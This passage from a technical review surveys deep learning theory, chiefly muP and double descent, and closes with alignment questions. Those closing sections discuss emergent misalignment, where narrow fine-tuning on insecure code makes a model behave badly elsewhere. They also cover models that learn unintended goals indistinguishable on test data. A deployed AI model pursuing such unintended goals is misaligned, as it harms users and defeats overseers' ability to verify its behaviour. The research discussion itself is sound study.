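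Because TRAK takes its gradients after training, when the network has already learned its features, it avoids the tangent kernel's main weakness as a theory of learning. But it doesn't rely on the infinite-width limit, so its estimates are only as accurate as the linear approximation around the trained network.

### How much credit does theory deserve?

*Quick Paper Review*, a post that shares an author with *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory*, calls μP a notable exception in a field with few practical results. But it says engineers could have found the same rules by experiment or with a simple toy model. It also says that the engineers its author has spoken to have not found academic theory useful for large language models.

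The one-step calculation above recovers the main idea of μP in a few lines. Engineers had also found part of μP on their own. Yang and colleagues noticed that fairseq, a popular toolkit for training translation models, already scaled its embeddings as the original version of μP does.

Still, finding the right toy model is much easier when you know what it should show. But Yang and Hu published the scaling rules in 2020, before the large transfer experiments. They also predicted that the largest usable learning rate would shrink as $1/n$ under the standard rules and stay constant under μP, and confirmed both predictions with networks trained on CIFAR-10. Engineers would probably have found workable rules eventually, but theorists found them first. The list of models trained with μP suggests that the theorists' work has been more useful than those conversations with engineers imply.

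*Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory*, written a few days later, gives theorists more credit. Its author had remembered μP as one brilliant person's achievement, but then learned how much it owed to the earlier work on signals in random networks. The post concludes that this line of research has made cumulative progress and produced predictions that held up in practice.

Kosson and colleagues' results show that the theory's explanation of why learning rates transfer across widths is at best incomplete. The results do support the goal behind μP, since weight decay helped by keeping the rate at which features change about the same at every width. μP helps engineers choose a learning rate, but it doesn't answer the much broader question theorists started with, which is how well a trained network will do on new data.

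## What causes double descent?

Research on double descent examines how test error changes as a model grows. In the textbook account, test error follows a U-shaped curve. A very small model misses real patterns in the data, an error statisticians call bias. A larger model captures more of these patterns but also fits the noise in its training set, so its predictions would change a lot if it were trained on a different sample. This sensitivity is called variance. Bias falls with size and variance rises, so test error is lowest at an intermediate size.

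### A second descent

Belkin and colleagues extended the curve past the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can fit its training data exactly. Their clearest example is a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights stay at random values, so training sets only the output weights. When many exact fits existed, they chose the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights.

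With 10,000 MNIST images, test error first followed the U. It peaked at 10,000 hidden units, where the model was useless as a classifier. With more units, the error fell again, eventually below the bottom of the U. The limit of infinitely many units, which is kernel regression with a Gaussian kernel, did best.

They found a similar curve for two-layer networks when they trained both layers on 4,000 MNIST images. The network has to match ten outputs for each image, so an exact fit takes about 40,000 parameters, or 50 hidden units. The curve peaked near that size.

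Belkin and colleagues attributed the second descent to smaller weights. A larger model can fit the training data exactly in more ways, so the smallest weight norm that gives an exact fit can be lower. When they fitted ten points with 40 random ReLU units, the norm was about 695 (after adjusting for the number of units) and the fitted curve was jagged. With 4,000 units, the norm was about 159 and the curve looked smooth.

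The name "double descent" comes from their paper, but *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the phenomenon back to 1989, when Vallet and others found the peak in minimum-norm linear classifiers trained on artificial data. A year later, Opper and other physicists proved for a special case that the error falls on both sides of the peak. In 2000, Duin published similar curves for real data.

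Belkin and colleagues suggest several reasons why most researchers had overlooked double descent. Statisticians usually worked with a small, fixed set of features or added regularization, which hides the peak. People who trained neural networks often stopped early, which has a similar effect. The peak is also narrow enough to miss.

### Why the error peaks

A linear model with two weights and two training examples is enough to show the cause. Suppose the correct label is just the first feature, and the two training inputs are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 1.1)$. Both labels should be 1, but noise lowers the second one to 0.9. An exact fit has to satisfy

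$$w_1 + w_2 = 1, \qquad w_1 + 1.1\,w_2 = 0.9.$$

Subtracting the equations gives $w_2=-1$, so $w_1=2$. The correct weights are $w_1=1$ and $w_2=0$. On the new input $(1,-1)$, the model predicts 3 instead of 1, so noise of 0.1 causes an error of 2.

The two inputs are almost identical, so the model needs large weights to fit the difference between their labels. Each singular value $s$ of the data matrix, which has one row per example, measures how much the training inputs vary along one direction. Fitting noise of size $\varepsilon$ along that direction takes weights of size $\varepsilon/s$. The singular values here are about 2.05 and 0.049, so the model amplifies noise along the second direction about twentyfold.

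We can now add a third feature that has nothing to do with the label and is 1 in the first example and −1 in the second. Infinitely many solutions now fit the data exactly, and the minimum-norm solution has weights of about 0.45, 0.47 and 0.07. Without the noise they would be 0.48, 0.50 and 0.02. The noise changes each weight by less than 0.05, far less than it did with two features, because the third feature has raised the smaller singular value to 1.41.

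The weights are still wrong, though. The minimum-norm solution splits the weight almost equally between the first two features, which look nearly the same in the training data, although only the first matters. This bias would remain even if the labels had no noise.

Large random datasets behave the same way. If the entries of a data matrix with $n$ examples and $p$ features are independent with variance 1, its nonzero singular values lie roughly between $|\sqrt n-\sqrt p|$ and $\sqrt n+\sqrt p$. With 100 examples, the smallest singular value is about 5 for 25 features, close to 0 for 100 features and about 10 for 400 features.

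### A formula for the curve

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, calculated the whole curve for this kind of data. The label is a linear function of the features plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $r^2$ is the sum of the squared true weights. Let $\gamma=p/n$ be the number of parameters per example. When $n$ and $p$ are large, the excess error, meaning the squared error on new inputs beyond the unavoidable noise, is

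$$\begin{cases}\sigma^2\,\dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} & \text{if } \gamma<1,\\[2ex] r^2\Big(1-\dfrac1\gamma\Big)+\sigma^2\,\dfrac{1}{\gamma-1} & \text{if } \gamma>1.\end{cases}$$

| Parameters per example, $\gamma$ | Excess error | Example with $r^2=5\sigma^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $\sigma^2$ | $\sigma^2$ |
| 0.9 | $9\sigma^2$ | $9\sigma^2$ |
| 1.1 | $0.09r^2+10\sigma^2$ | $10.5\sigma^2$ |
| 2 | $0.5r^2+\sigma^2$ | $3.5\sigma^2$ |

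The $\sigma^2$ terms are the variance. They grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1 from either side, and so does the norm of the weights. Above the threshold, adding features lowers the variance because the minimum-norm solution can spread the noise over more weights.

The term with $r^2$ is the bias. The minimum-norm solution is a combination of the $n$ training inputs, so it can capture only the part of the true weights that lies in their span. On average, that part accounts for a fraction $n/p=1/\gamma$ of $r^2$, and the model misses the rest.

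*From Approximation to Emergence* stresses that double descent is consistent with the division of error into bias and variance. Textbooks were wrong only in assuming that variance always rises with the number of parameters.

The formula also predicts that more data can increase the error. With 500 features and $r^2=5\sigma^2$, increasing the training set from 250 examples to about 455 lowers $\gamma$ from 2 to 1.1 and triples the excess error.

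However, it doesn't explain why the largest models should be the best. Always predicting zero has an excess error of $r^2$, or $5\sigma^2$ in the example. The best model above the threshold has $\gamma\approx1.8$ and an error of about $3.5\sigma^2$, and larger models do worse. Every model with $\gamma$ below 0.5 has an error below $\sigma^2$. Hastie and colleagues show that with independent features of equal variance, the model with the lowest error is always below the threshold if the model includes all the relevant features.

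They then changed the data to see when large models do best. If the label also depends on features that the model leaves out, adding features reduces the bias, and the error can be lowest above the threshold, though it rises again for very large $\gamma$. In another version, every feature is a noisy measurement of the same few hidden variables, as when many thermometers measure one temperature. Each extra feature then adds information about the hidden variables, and for natural settings the error keeps falling as $\gamma$ grows. This version most resembles Belkin and colleagues' results. Small singular values explain the peak, but whether the second descent goes below the first depends on the data.

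### When is fitting noise harmless?

A model above the threshold fits the noise in its training labels exactly. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when the minimum-norm solution can do this and still predict almost as well as the best linear model.

The answer depends on how much the inputs vary in different directions. Let $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ be the variances along the main directions of the data. The first $k$ directions are strong and the rest are weak. The effective number of weak directions is

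$$R=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2},$$

which is simply their number if they all have the same variance, and less if a few of them dominate. Up to constant factors, the noise in the labels adds

$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac kn+\frac nR\Big)$$

to the error. The cutoff $k$ is the smallest number for which the total variance of the remaining directions is at least a fixed multiple of $n$ times the largest of them. If no small enough $k$ exists, the noise adds at least a constant fraction of $\sigma^2$.

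With 1,000 examples, 10 directions with variance 1 and 100,000 directions with variance 0.0001, the noise adds $\sigma^2(0.01+0.01)$ to the test error, or about 2% of $\sigma^2$, ignoring constants. If there were only 1,000 low-variance directions, the overfitting would not be benign.

The model can store label noise in the weak directions with little effect on its predictions for new inputs. Each training example has its own random pattern across the 100,000 weak directions, and the model can match a noisy label by adding a multiple of that pattern to its weights. A new input's pattern has almost no overlap with those of the training examples, so the stored noise hardly affects its prediction. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier stored noise in the same way, which is why it generalized even though uniform convergence failed.

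The weak directions also act as a regularizer. The squared length of each example's weak pattern is about $100{,}000\times0.0001=10$, and the patterns of different examples hardly overlap. The fit in the strong directions is therefore nearly the same as in ridge regression with a ridge of 10. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) calls this effect self-induced regularization.

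Bartlett and colleagues' theorem also requires the total variance to be small compared with $n$ times the largest variance, so that the model doesn't miss the signal. In the example, the total is 20, far below 1,000. If all directions have the same variance, as in Hastie and colleagues' formula, having many more directions than examples reduces the effect of the noise but also makes the model miss most of the signal.

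These conditions are fairly restrictive. Bartlett and colleagues found that when data has infinitely many directions and a fixed distribution, the variances have to shrink at almost exactly one rate, just fast enough for their sum to be finite. Benign overfitting is much more common when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. In that setting, adding a little independent noise to every input feature can produce it.

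The theorem also assumes that the best prediction is a linear function of the features. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that without this assumption, the minimum-norm solution generally stays worse than the best linear model, even if the variances are ideal. Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't directly cover neural networks, even lazy ones, because a lazy network's features lack the independence the proof needs.

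### Regularization can remove the peak

If tiny singular values cause the peak, a method that limits the weights along those directions should remove it. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, tested this idea with ridge regression, which minimizes the squared training error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of squared weights. (This $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, not a variance.) For $d$ independent features of equal variance, a direction with singular value $s$ contributes

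$$\frac{r^2\lambda^2/d+\sigma^2s^2}{(s^2+\lambda)^2}$$

to the excess error. Without a penalty, this is $\sigma^2/s^2$ for any direction in which the data vary at all.

One of their examples has 500 features, $r^2=1$ and $\sigma^2=0.25$. Near the threshold, a singular value might be as small as 0.05. Without a penalty, the direction with that singular value adds 100 to the error, a hundred times the error from always predicting zero. The best penalty, $\lambda=d\sigma^2/r^2=125$, reduces this contribution to about 0.002. A typical direction, with $s^2=500$, contributes 0.0005 without the penalty and 0.0004 with it. The penalty therefore shrinks the estimate almost to zero in directions where the data contain almost no information, and it barely changes the error from the others.

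Nakkiran and colleagues proved that with the best penalty, more data never increases the average test error on this kind of problem. They proved the same for larger models, if the penalty is chosen separately for each size. Convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 behaved similarly. As the networks grew, their test error peaked with little or no weight decay, but fell almost steadily with the best weight decay for each network.

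Another of their experiments is good evidence for the role of singular values. Fifteen of the 30 features had ten times the variance of the other fifteen. As the training set grew, test error without a penalty peaked near 15 examples, just enough to determine the weights of the high-variance features, and again at 30, enough to determine all the weights. Tuned ridge regression removed both peaks.

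Even with the best regularization, adding training examples can increase error. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a case with one clean feature and one rare, very noisy one, in which the error under the best penalty was below 8.157 with one example and above 8.179 with two. This increase is tiny compared with the peaks in models without a penalty.

In Hastie and colleagues' formula, ridge regression with the best penalty always beats the minimum-norm solution. But when the features are noisy measurements of a few hidden variables, the best penalty shrinks to zero for very large models. This makes sense if the many weak directions already act as a ridge penalty.

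### Two kinds of complexity on one axis

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that double descent in non-neural models doesn't contradict the textbook curve. They repeated Belkin and colleagues' experiments with decision trees, boosting and random features, and examined how each model grew.

A decision tree sorts inputs into groups, called leaves, and predicts the average label in each. Belkin and colleagues first added leaves to a single tree until it fitted the training data. That tree couldn't usefully grow any further, so they averaged increasing numbers of fully grown trees. They plotted the total number of leaves along one axis.

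When Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves per tree and the number of trees separately, the second descent disappeared. With a fixed number of trees, adding leaves gave an error curve that was U-shaped or that fell and levelled off. With a fixed number of leaves per tree, adding trees only lowered the error, because averaging cancels some of the noise. The second descent began where Belkin and colleagues had switched from adding leaves to adding trees. Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching earlier.

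Random features are a harder case because the model appears to grow in only one way. Curth and colleagues proved that with more features than examples, the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to a two-step procedure, which first summarizes all the features by $n$ combinations of them, without using the labels, and then fits $n$ weights by ordinary least squares. Beyond the threshold, the number of fitted weights therefore stays at $n$, and extra features only improve the $n$ combinations. By controlling the number of fitted weights and the number of extra features separately, they could create several peaks, or a second descent in models that never fitted their training data exactly.

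They also proposed a better way to count parameters. All these models predict a weighted sum of the training labels, $f(x)=\sum_i s_i(x)\,y_i$. The effective number of parameters is

$$p_{\text{eff}}=n\times\text{average over test inputs of }\sum_i s_i(x)^2.$$

A model that averages the labels of the 10 nearest training examples gives each a weight of 0.1, so with 10,000 examples it has 1,000 effective parameters. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the number of effective parameters, all the double descent curves became U-shaped.

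This mostly agrees with Hastie and colleagues' explanation. If each label has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the prediction is $\sigma^2\sum_i s_i(x)^2$, so the effective number of parameters is $n/\sigma^2$ times the variance. With 1,000 examples and independent features of equal variance, the effective number is 1,000 for a model with 500 features, 9,000 for 900 features, 10,000 for 1,100 and 1,000 again for 2,000. The models with 500 and 2,000 features are equally sensitive to noise, so they have the same position on the new axis.

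It is then less surprising that the second descent disappears. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) objects that measures like this one rule out double descent by construction. Its own measure is based on how similar a model's features are for different inputs, and with that measure double descent remains for random features and random forests.

The same paper raises a different doubt about Belkin and colleagues' neural network experiments on MNIST. Belkin and colleagues started each network below the threshold from the trained weights of a smaller one, but started the networks above it from random weights. The second descent began exactly where the starting weights changed, so the change may have caused it. However, Belkin and colleagues also reported runs in which every network started from random weights. Those results were noisier but still showed a second descent,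 so the change is probably not the whole explanation.

### The Bayesian account

Polson and Sokolov (2025), in *Bayesian Double Descent*, argue that the second descent comes from the model's prior, a description of which parameter values are plausible before anyone sees the data. A huge model can predict well if its prior favours small weights.

They also argue that this is compatible with Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. Bayesian model comparison penalizes a flexible model because it spreads its probability over more possible datasets. Consider the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. If we allow only sequences with a constant step, and the starting value and step are whole numbers from −50 to 50, there are 10,201 equally likely possibilities, so this one has a probability of about 0.0001. A cubic formula can also produce the sequence, but it can produce so many others that it gives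 this one a much lower probability. This penalty applies when comparing models, but the prior still restrains the weights within a large model.

If the prior gives each of $d$ weights an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $r^2/d$, the Bayesian estimate is exactly ridge regression with $\lambda=d\sigma^2/r^2$, the same penalty that Nakkiran and colleagues found to be best. The minimum-norm solution is the limit as $\lambda$ goes to zero, which is the Bayesian estimate for labels with no noise. The prior therefore explains the second descent, while the peak comes from treating noisy labels as exact. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that, averaged over the prior, the best Bayesian estimate never gets worse with more data or a larger model.

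Polson and Sokolov's practical advice is less convincing. They fitted polynomials of degree 1 to 50 to 20 noisy points from a sine wave. The error was lowest around degree 5, peaked near degree 20 and fell again beyond degree 30. They conclude that we can "over-parametrise and get a good model for free" instead of searching for the best degree. But they only report that the error at degree 50 was lower than at the peak, not that it was as low as at degree 5.

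For linear models, the main accounts are mostly different descriptions of the same calculation. They differ on whether the number of parameters is a sensible measure of complexity, and so on whether double descent should have been surprising. The interpolation threshold matters less than it first seemed. Loog and colleagues note that linear support vector machines, which choose the boundary with the widest margin between two classes, showed no peak in the early experiments.

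The explanation is less certain for neural networks that learn their features. Hastie and colleagues study models whose features are fixed in advance, and they warn that learning the features could change the results considerably. Belkin and colleagues calculate the minimum-norm solution for their random-feature models, but for fully trained networks they only conjecture that gradient descent also tends to find small-norm solutions.

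## Does double descent matter for large networks in practice?

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for double descent in deep networks that learn their own features. They trained ResNets and five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and transformers that translate German into English or English into French. They varied each network's size through its width and trained for a very long time, up to 4,000 passes through the data for the ResNets. In many runs they also gave 5–20% of the training images a random wrong label.

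### Size, training time and data

When some training labels were wrong, the ResNets' test error on CIFAR-10 fell as the networks got wider, rose to a peak near the width at which a network could first fit its training data, and then fell again. With correct labels, the peak shrank to a plateau. On CIFAR-100 and in translation, the error peaked even without added label noise. Anything that made the training data harder to fit, such as more label noise, more examples or altered copies of the images, moved the peak towards larger networks.

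Double descent can also happen during a single training run, though it appeared only in runs with added label noise. A large ResNet's test error fell, rose as the network began to fit the wrong labels, and fell again. A medium-sized network could barely fit the data, so its error fell and then rose, and stopping early worked best. A small network's error kept falling.

More data can also hurt, because it moves the peak to larger networks, so a network that was well past the peak may end up on it. At some sizes, transformers trained on 18,000 sentence pairs translated worse than same-sized ones trained on 4,000. For some convolutional networks, four times as many images made no difference. However, Nakkiran and colleagues never saw more data hurt when they stopped each run at the point where the network performed best. Early stopping usually removed the other forms of double descent too. The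 exception was a group of ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 with correct labels.

To cover all three forms, they defined the *effective model complexity* of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit almost perfectly:

$$\text{EMC} = \max\{n : \text{average training error on } n \text{ examples} \le \varepsilon\}.$$

Wider networks and longer training both raise effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with near-zero training error. Nakkiran and colleagues conjectured that raising this number lowers test error when it is sufficiently far below or above the number of training examples, but may increase test error when the two are close. Unlike Rademacher complexity, effective model complexity depends on the true labels and the training procedure, so it can account for peaks in test error that move with label noise or training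 time.

The conjecture is vague, as they admit. They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 by rule of thumb, have no definition of "sufficiently", and don't fully understand what determines the width of the critical interval. If a network's error rises outside the interval, one can widen the interval to include that network. But the conjecture does predict where the peak should be, and the experiments could have contradicted that prediction.

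### Does the linear explanation carry over?

Nakkiran and colleagues suspected that test error peaks in deep networks for the same reason as in linear models, where only one model fits the training data exactly at the threshold and that fit is very sensitive to noise. They called the full mechanism an open question. Cheng and Spiegel wrote that it was still open in November 2026 (*Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*).

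Cheng and Spiegel's own experiments support the noise explanation. If each network near the threshold fits the noise in its own arbitrary way, averaging the predictions of many networks should cancel much of the resulting error. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with completely random labels. The best possible prediction is then 10% for each of the ten classes, which gives a loss of $\ln 10$, or 2.303 nats. Near the peak, ordinary networks had an average loss of 8.659 nats, because they assigned high probabilities to wrong classes. Averaging over networks sampled with a noisy form of gradient descent that favours small weights gave a loss of 2.303 nats. With 20% label noise, this average also showed no pronounced peak.

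The sampling method also regularizes the networks, so averaging may not account for the whole effect. Averaging ordinary networks is a cleaner test. With 20% noise, averages of 32 or more networks no longer got worse between two widths near the peak, but averages of 16 networks still did when the labels were completely random.

The noise explanation therefore seems to apply at least partly to deep networks, but engineers can't find the threshold by counting parameters. The threshold depends on the labels, the optimizer and the length of training, so they have to find it by experiment.

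### Why error can fall twice during training

Double descent over training time needs a further explanation, because the number of parameters doesn't change during training. Pezeshki (2021), in *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, attributes it to features that a network learns at different speeds. The error rises as the fast features start to overfit, then falls again as the network begins to fit the slow ones.

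A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose training has yet to learn a share $a$ of the signal in some group of features. If the signal has size $v^2$ and fully fitting the noise adds $\sigma^2$, the group contributes an error of

$$a^2v^2 + (1-a)^2\sigma^2.$$

Suppose a fast group has $v^2=1$ and $\sigma^2=0.5$, and a slow group, which the network learns a thousand times more slowly, has $v^2=1$ and $\sigma^2=0.1$. The total error starts at 2, falls to about 1.3 when the network has learned two thirds of the fast signal, and rises to about 1.5 as the network fits the noise in the fast group. Much later the network learns the slow group, and the error falls to about 0.6. Stopping training at the first minimum would leave more than twice the final error.

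Stephenson (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, built a similar model, in which the second descent requires a critical amount of noise and features that are informative but slow to learn. Above a second, higher noise level, early stopping is still the better choice. Stephenson also found two ways to eliminate double descent in deep networks. Removing the slow features from the inputs made the networks generalize worse, but changing the training dynamics matched or improved on standard training. *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (2024) finds another cause that is absent from one-layer models, so the list of causes may be incomplete even for linear networks.

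The second descent doesn't always last. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the test loss of larger image-generating models fell until about 10,000 updates, rose, and fell again. With still more training, every sufficiently expressive model moved back towards memorizing its training images, so training these models for longer is risky.

### How close are today's models to the threshold?

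Developers usually pretrain a language model by passing once, or nearly once, over an enormous amount of text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on random sequences, which a model can only memorize, and estimated that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. On both random sequences and web text, test loss got worse as the information in the training set approached the model's capacity, then improved quickly once the training set exceeded that capacity.

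At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even if each token carried only one bit of information, the training data would contain about 500 times as much as the model can store, so the model is far from fitting its data exactly. The capacity estimate extrapolates from much smaller models, but the margin is so large that the exact figure hardly matters.

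A single pass also leaves little room for ordinary overfitting, since each passage is new to the model. *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (Li and Goldenfeld, 2026) describes double descent as a feature of training that reuses a finite dataset. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) notes that double descent generally doesn't appear in scaling studies of language models or vision transformers, and suggests regularization and early stopping as the reason. For language models, the single pass over so much text seems enough to explain its absence.

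When developers train large networks without repeating data, they get far more from scaling laws than from double descent, because they can use scaling laws to decide how to divide a computing budget between model size and data. Double descent becomes relevant when the data repeat.

#### Repeated text

Large text collections contain duplicates even after careful cleaning. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens each, usually with 90% fresh text and 10% from a small repeated set. A few repeats did little harm, and so did very many repeats of a tiny set. Repeat counts in between did much more harm. With about 100 repeats, an 800-million-parameter model did nearly as badly as one with 340 million. The damage was worst where the models began to memorize the repeated text. When 90% of the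 tokens were repeats, the test loss fell, rose and fell again during training.

This can mislead anyone who extrapolates from small models. With 122 repeats, models of up to about 100 million parameters followed the usual scaling law closely, but larger ones did much worse than it predicted. Average loss can also hide some of the harm. In one experiment with 3% repeated data, the models continued a repeated paragraph only as well as models a third of their size, although their overall loss matched that of models at most 15% smaller.

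Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with token budgets closer to current practice. For a model with 344 million parameters, repeating a set of 4.5 million tokens about 155 times raised the loss most. Across their experiments, the worst repetition raised the loss by only 1–4%, so "destroys" in the title is an exaggeration. But loss falls slowly as computation increases, and the 344-million-parameter model did only as well as a run without repeats that used 67% of the computation. They found the same kind of peak in a linear regression with duplicated examples, which suggests that the linear theory captures something real about language models.

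#### When fresh text runs out

Developers may soon have to train on the same data repeatedly, because computing power is growing faster than the supply of text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, simulated this by training on only 200 million tokens. With the usual settings, too many passes over the data or too many parameters increased the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. When they retuned the learning rate, number of passes and weight decay for each model size, the loss fell steadily as models grew. The best weight decay for the largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1.

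Kim and colleagues point out that the theory of regularized regression predicts this. They found the right regularization strength by trial and error, but theorists had correctly described the shape of the curve years earlier. Averaging models also helped. An average of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than the 3.43 that their fitted curve predicts for a single infinitely large model.

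The advice reverses when text is plentiful. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) finds that stronger weight decay worsens results at every computing budget when models train with a single pass over the data, but that the best strength rises as data become scarce relative to computation. Scaling laws can therefore include repetition and regularization, and developers can use them to choose the amount of weight decay without knowing where the interpolation threshold is.

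#### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning datasets are often small enough for a model to memorize. Ma (2026), in *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity*, fine-tuned a small image transformer on 5,000 CIFAR-100 images, 20% of them with wrong labels. The size of a LoRA update depends on its rank, the width of its two thin matrices. Test loss was lowest at rank 1, rose steeply at ranks 16 to 24 as the model became able to fit the wrong labels, and peaked at rank 64. It then fell slowly, matching ordinary fine-tuning of the same layers only at rank 576, where LoRA trains four times as many weights. With correct labels, test loss just rose mildly with rank.

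A 7-billion-parameter language model also showed a second descent, to below its earlier minimum, but it did worse at every rank than with ordinary fine-tuning. Choosing a bigger update because double descent seemed to imply that bigger is always better would have sacrificed LoRA's main advantage, its small size, with no gain over ordinary fine-tuning. Counting parameters didn't help find the threshold either. In the image model, the new output layer had 19,300 parameters, nearly four per training image, but couldn't fit the data by itself.

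Memorization sometimes accompanies better results for other reasons. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained language models on long worked solutions to problems. With the same number of updates, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 39% on three reasoning tests after 32 passes over 1,600 solutions, compared with 17% after one pass over 51,200. The gains levelled off once the model had memorized its training set, while its loss on held-out solutions was still rising.

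The held-out loss didn't come back down, so this isn't double descent. Part of the gain came from the model learning to finish its answers, which it did only 24% of the time after one pass and about 89% of the time after 32. Kopiczko and colleagues leave the rest of the gain as an open problem. Too much repetition can also hurt performance. A smaller model's score fell from 29% after 8 passes to 12% after 128.

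### Do larger models choose simpler functions?

Hubinger (2019), in *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"*, drew a lesson for AI alignment from the experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues. Past the threshold, all the models fit the training data exactly, so the larger ones must do better on new data because of the training procedure's bias toward some exact fits over others. Larger models make more exact fits available, and Hubinger took the bias to favour simple functions. In a follow-up, Hubinger concluded that larger models can be simpler than smaller ones, and that the biases built into training won't disappear as models grow. This matters for alignment if some simple functions pursue goals that nobody intended.

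One commenter asked why the preferences should start to help only after the threshold, when they act throughout training. Hubinger replied that they mostly select among models that fit the data equally well, and that there are few such models at the threshold. This is essentially correct for linear regression without a penalty. The commenter accepted the linear account for model size and dataset size but doubted that it could explain the training-time form. A later explanation of that form is that features are learned at different speeds, which doesn't involve choosing among exact fits.

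Another objection was that "simple" has several meanings. A function with one sudden jump has a short description but isn't smooth, and some smooth functions need very long descriptions. Hubinger's argument about goals depends on training favouring short programs, and evidence that training favours smooth functions doesn't show that.

Later work supports the claim that larger models can be simpler, by some measures. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) calculates a network's effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in parameter space that the data determine. Among networks with almost no training loss, lower effective dimensionality was associated with better generalization. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) measures effective parameters separately for training images and new ones, and finds that bigger networks don't necessarily compute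 more complex functions on the new ones. The compressibility that Wilson attributes to larger models comes closest to what Hubinger meant, but knowing that a network's weights can be compressed into a small file reveals little about what goals the network has, if any.

The most damaging objection came from a commenter who expected powerful AI systems to have far too much training data to fit exactly, as was already true of the largest GPT-2 model in 2019. That prediction has held up well for pretraining, and Hubinger had limited the claim about simplicity to models with zero training error. The argument may still apply to fine-tuning on small datasets, or to pretraining if developers start reusing scarce text many times.

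Hubinger's broader point, that the preferences built into training matter, doesn't depend on double descent. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of Inception with a plain network of similar size is more direct evidence that what a network learns depends on its architecture and training as well as its data, and it doesn't require judging which function is simpler.

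## Which alignment questions can these theories answer?

If theorists finished all three programs, bounds would match the true error of any network, kernel theory would give the exact outputs of any lazy network, and double descent research would give the full curve of test error against model size, data and training time. Alignment researchers would still want to know what a model does when its inputs change, which goal it learned, how often it fails severely, and how its training data shaped the mechanisms inside it.

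### A certificate of 99.9% accuracy

Suppose a perfect bound guarantees that a chatbot answers 99.9% of queries acceptably. In a million queries from the same distribution, it can still fail about 1,000 times, and the guarantee doesn't identify the failures. They might be small slips scattered at random or include every answer about drug overdoses. Bounds work for any loss with a limited range, so a developer could certify the rate of one harm instead. But someone would have to judge whether that harm occurred in each answer in the data.

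The guarantee also no longer holds when the inputs change. Suppose the chatbot fails on every query of one kind and on no others. If that kind grows from 0.1% of the traffic to 5%, the chatbot will fail 50,000 times in a million queries. If no query becomes more than $k$ times as common, the failure rate is at most $k$ times 0.1%. This limit is useless once $k$ reaches 1,000, because it is then 100%, and no finite $k$ exists if people start asking questions that had no chance of appearing before.

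A perfect theory of double descent would help a developer choose a model size or weight decay that lowers the average error, but only on inputs from the same distribution as the training data. Kernel theory is more useful for unfamiliar inputs because its formula for a prediction applies to any input, so we could calculate what a lazy network will do before training it. We would still have to think of the input, though, and once the network is trained, running it gives the same answer.

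Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated prompts. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that the model's behaviour changes less on prompts that are less similar to the fine-tuning data, as measured in the original model's internal representations. A kernel computed from pretrained features would predict something similar, although this experiment didn't test one.

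### Same test error, different goals

A held-out test set can't distinguish two models that differ only outside the training distribution. Suppose a linear model with two features is trained on the inputs $(1, 2)$, labeled 1, and $(-1,-2)$, labeled −1. Any weights with $w_1+2w_2=1$ fit this data perfectly and make no errors on test data from the same distribution. The weights $(1, 0)$ use only the first feature, and $(0, 0.5)$ use only the second. On the new input $(1,-2)$, the first model outputs 1 and the second outputs −1.

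A perfect bound would assign both models an error of zero, but the theory of which solution training picks does predict the output on the new input. Gradient descent from zero finds the minimum-norm solution, $(0.2, 0.4)$, which outputs −0.6. This solution follows the second feature because that feature is larger. In a real network the features change during training, so we can't simply read off which one is larger.

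*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an agent's training environment as ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is optimal for both throughout training. The agent may then learn either goal.

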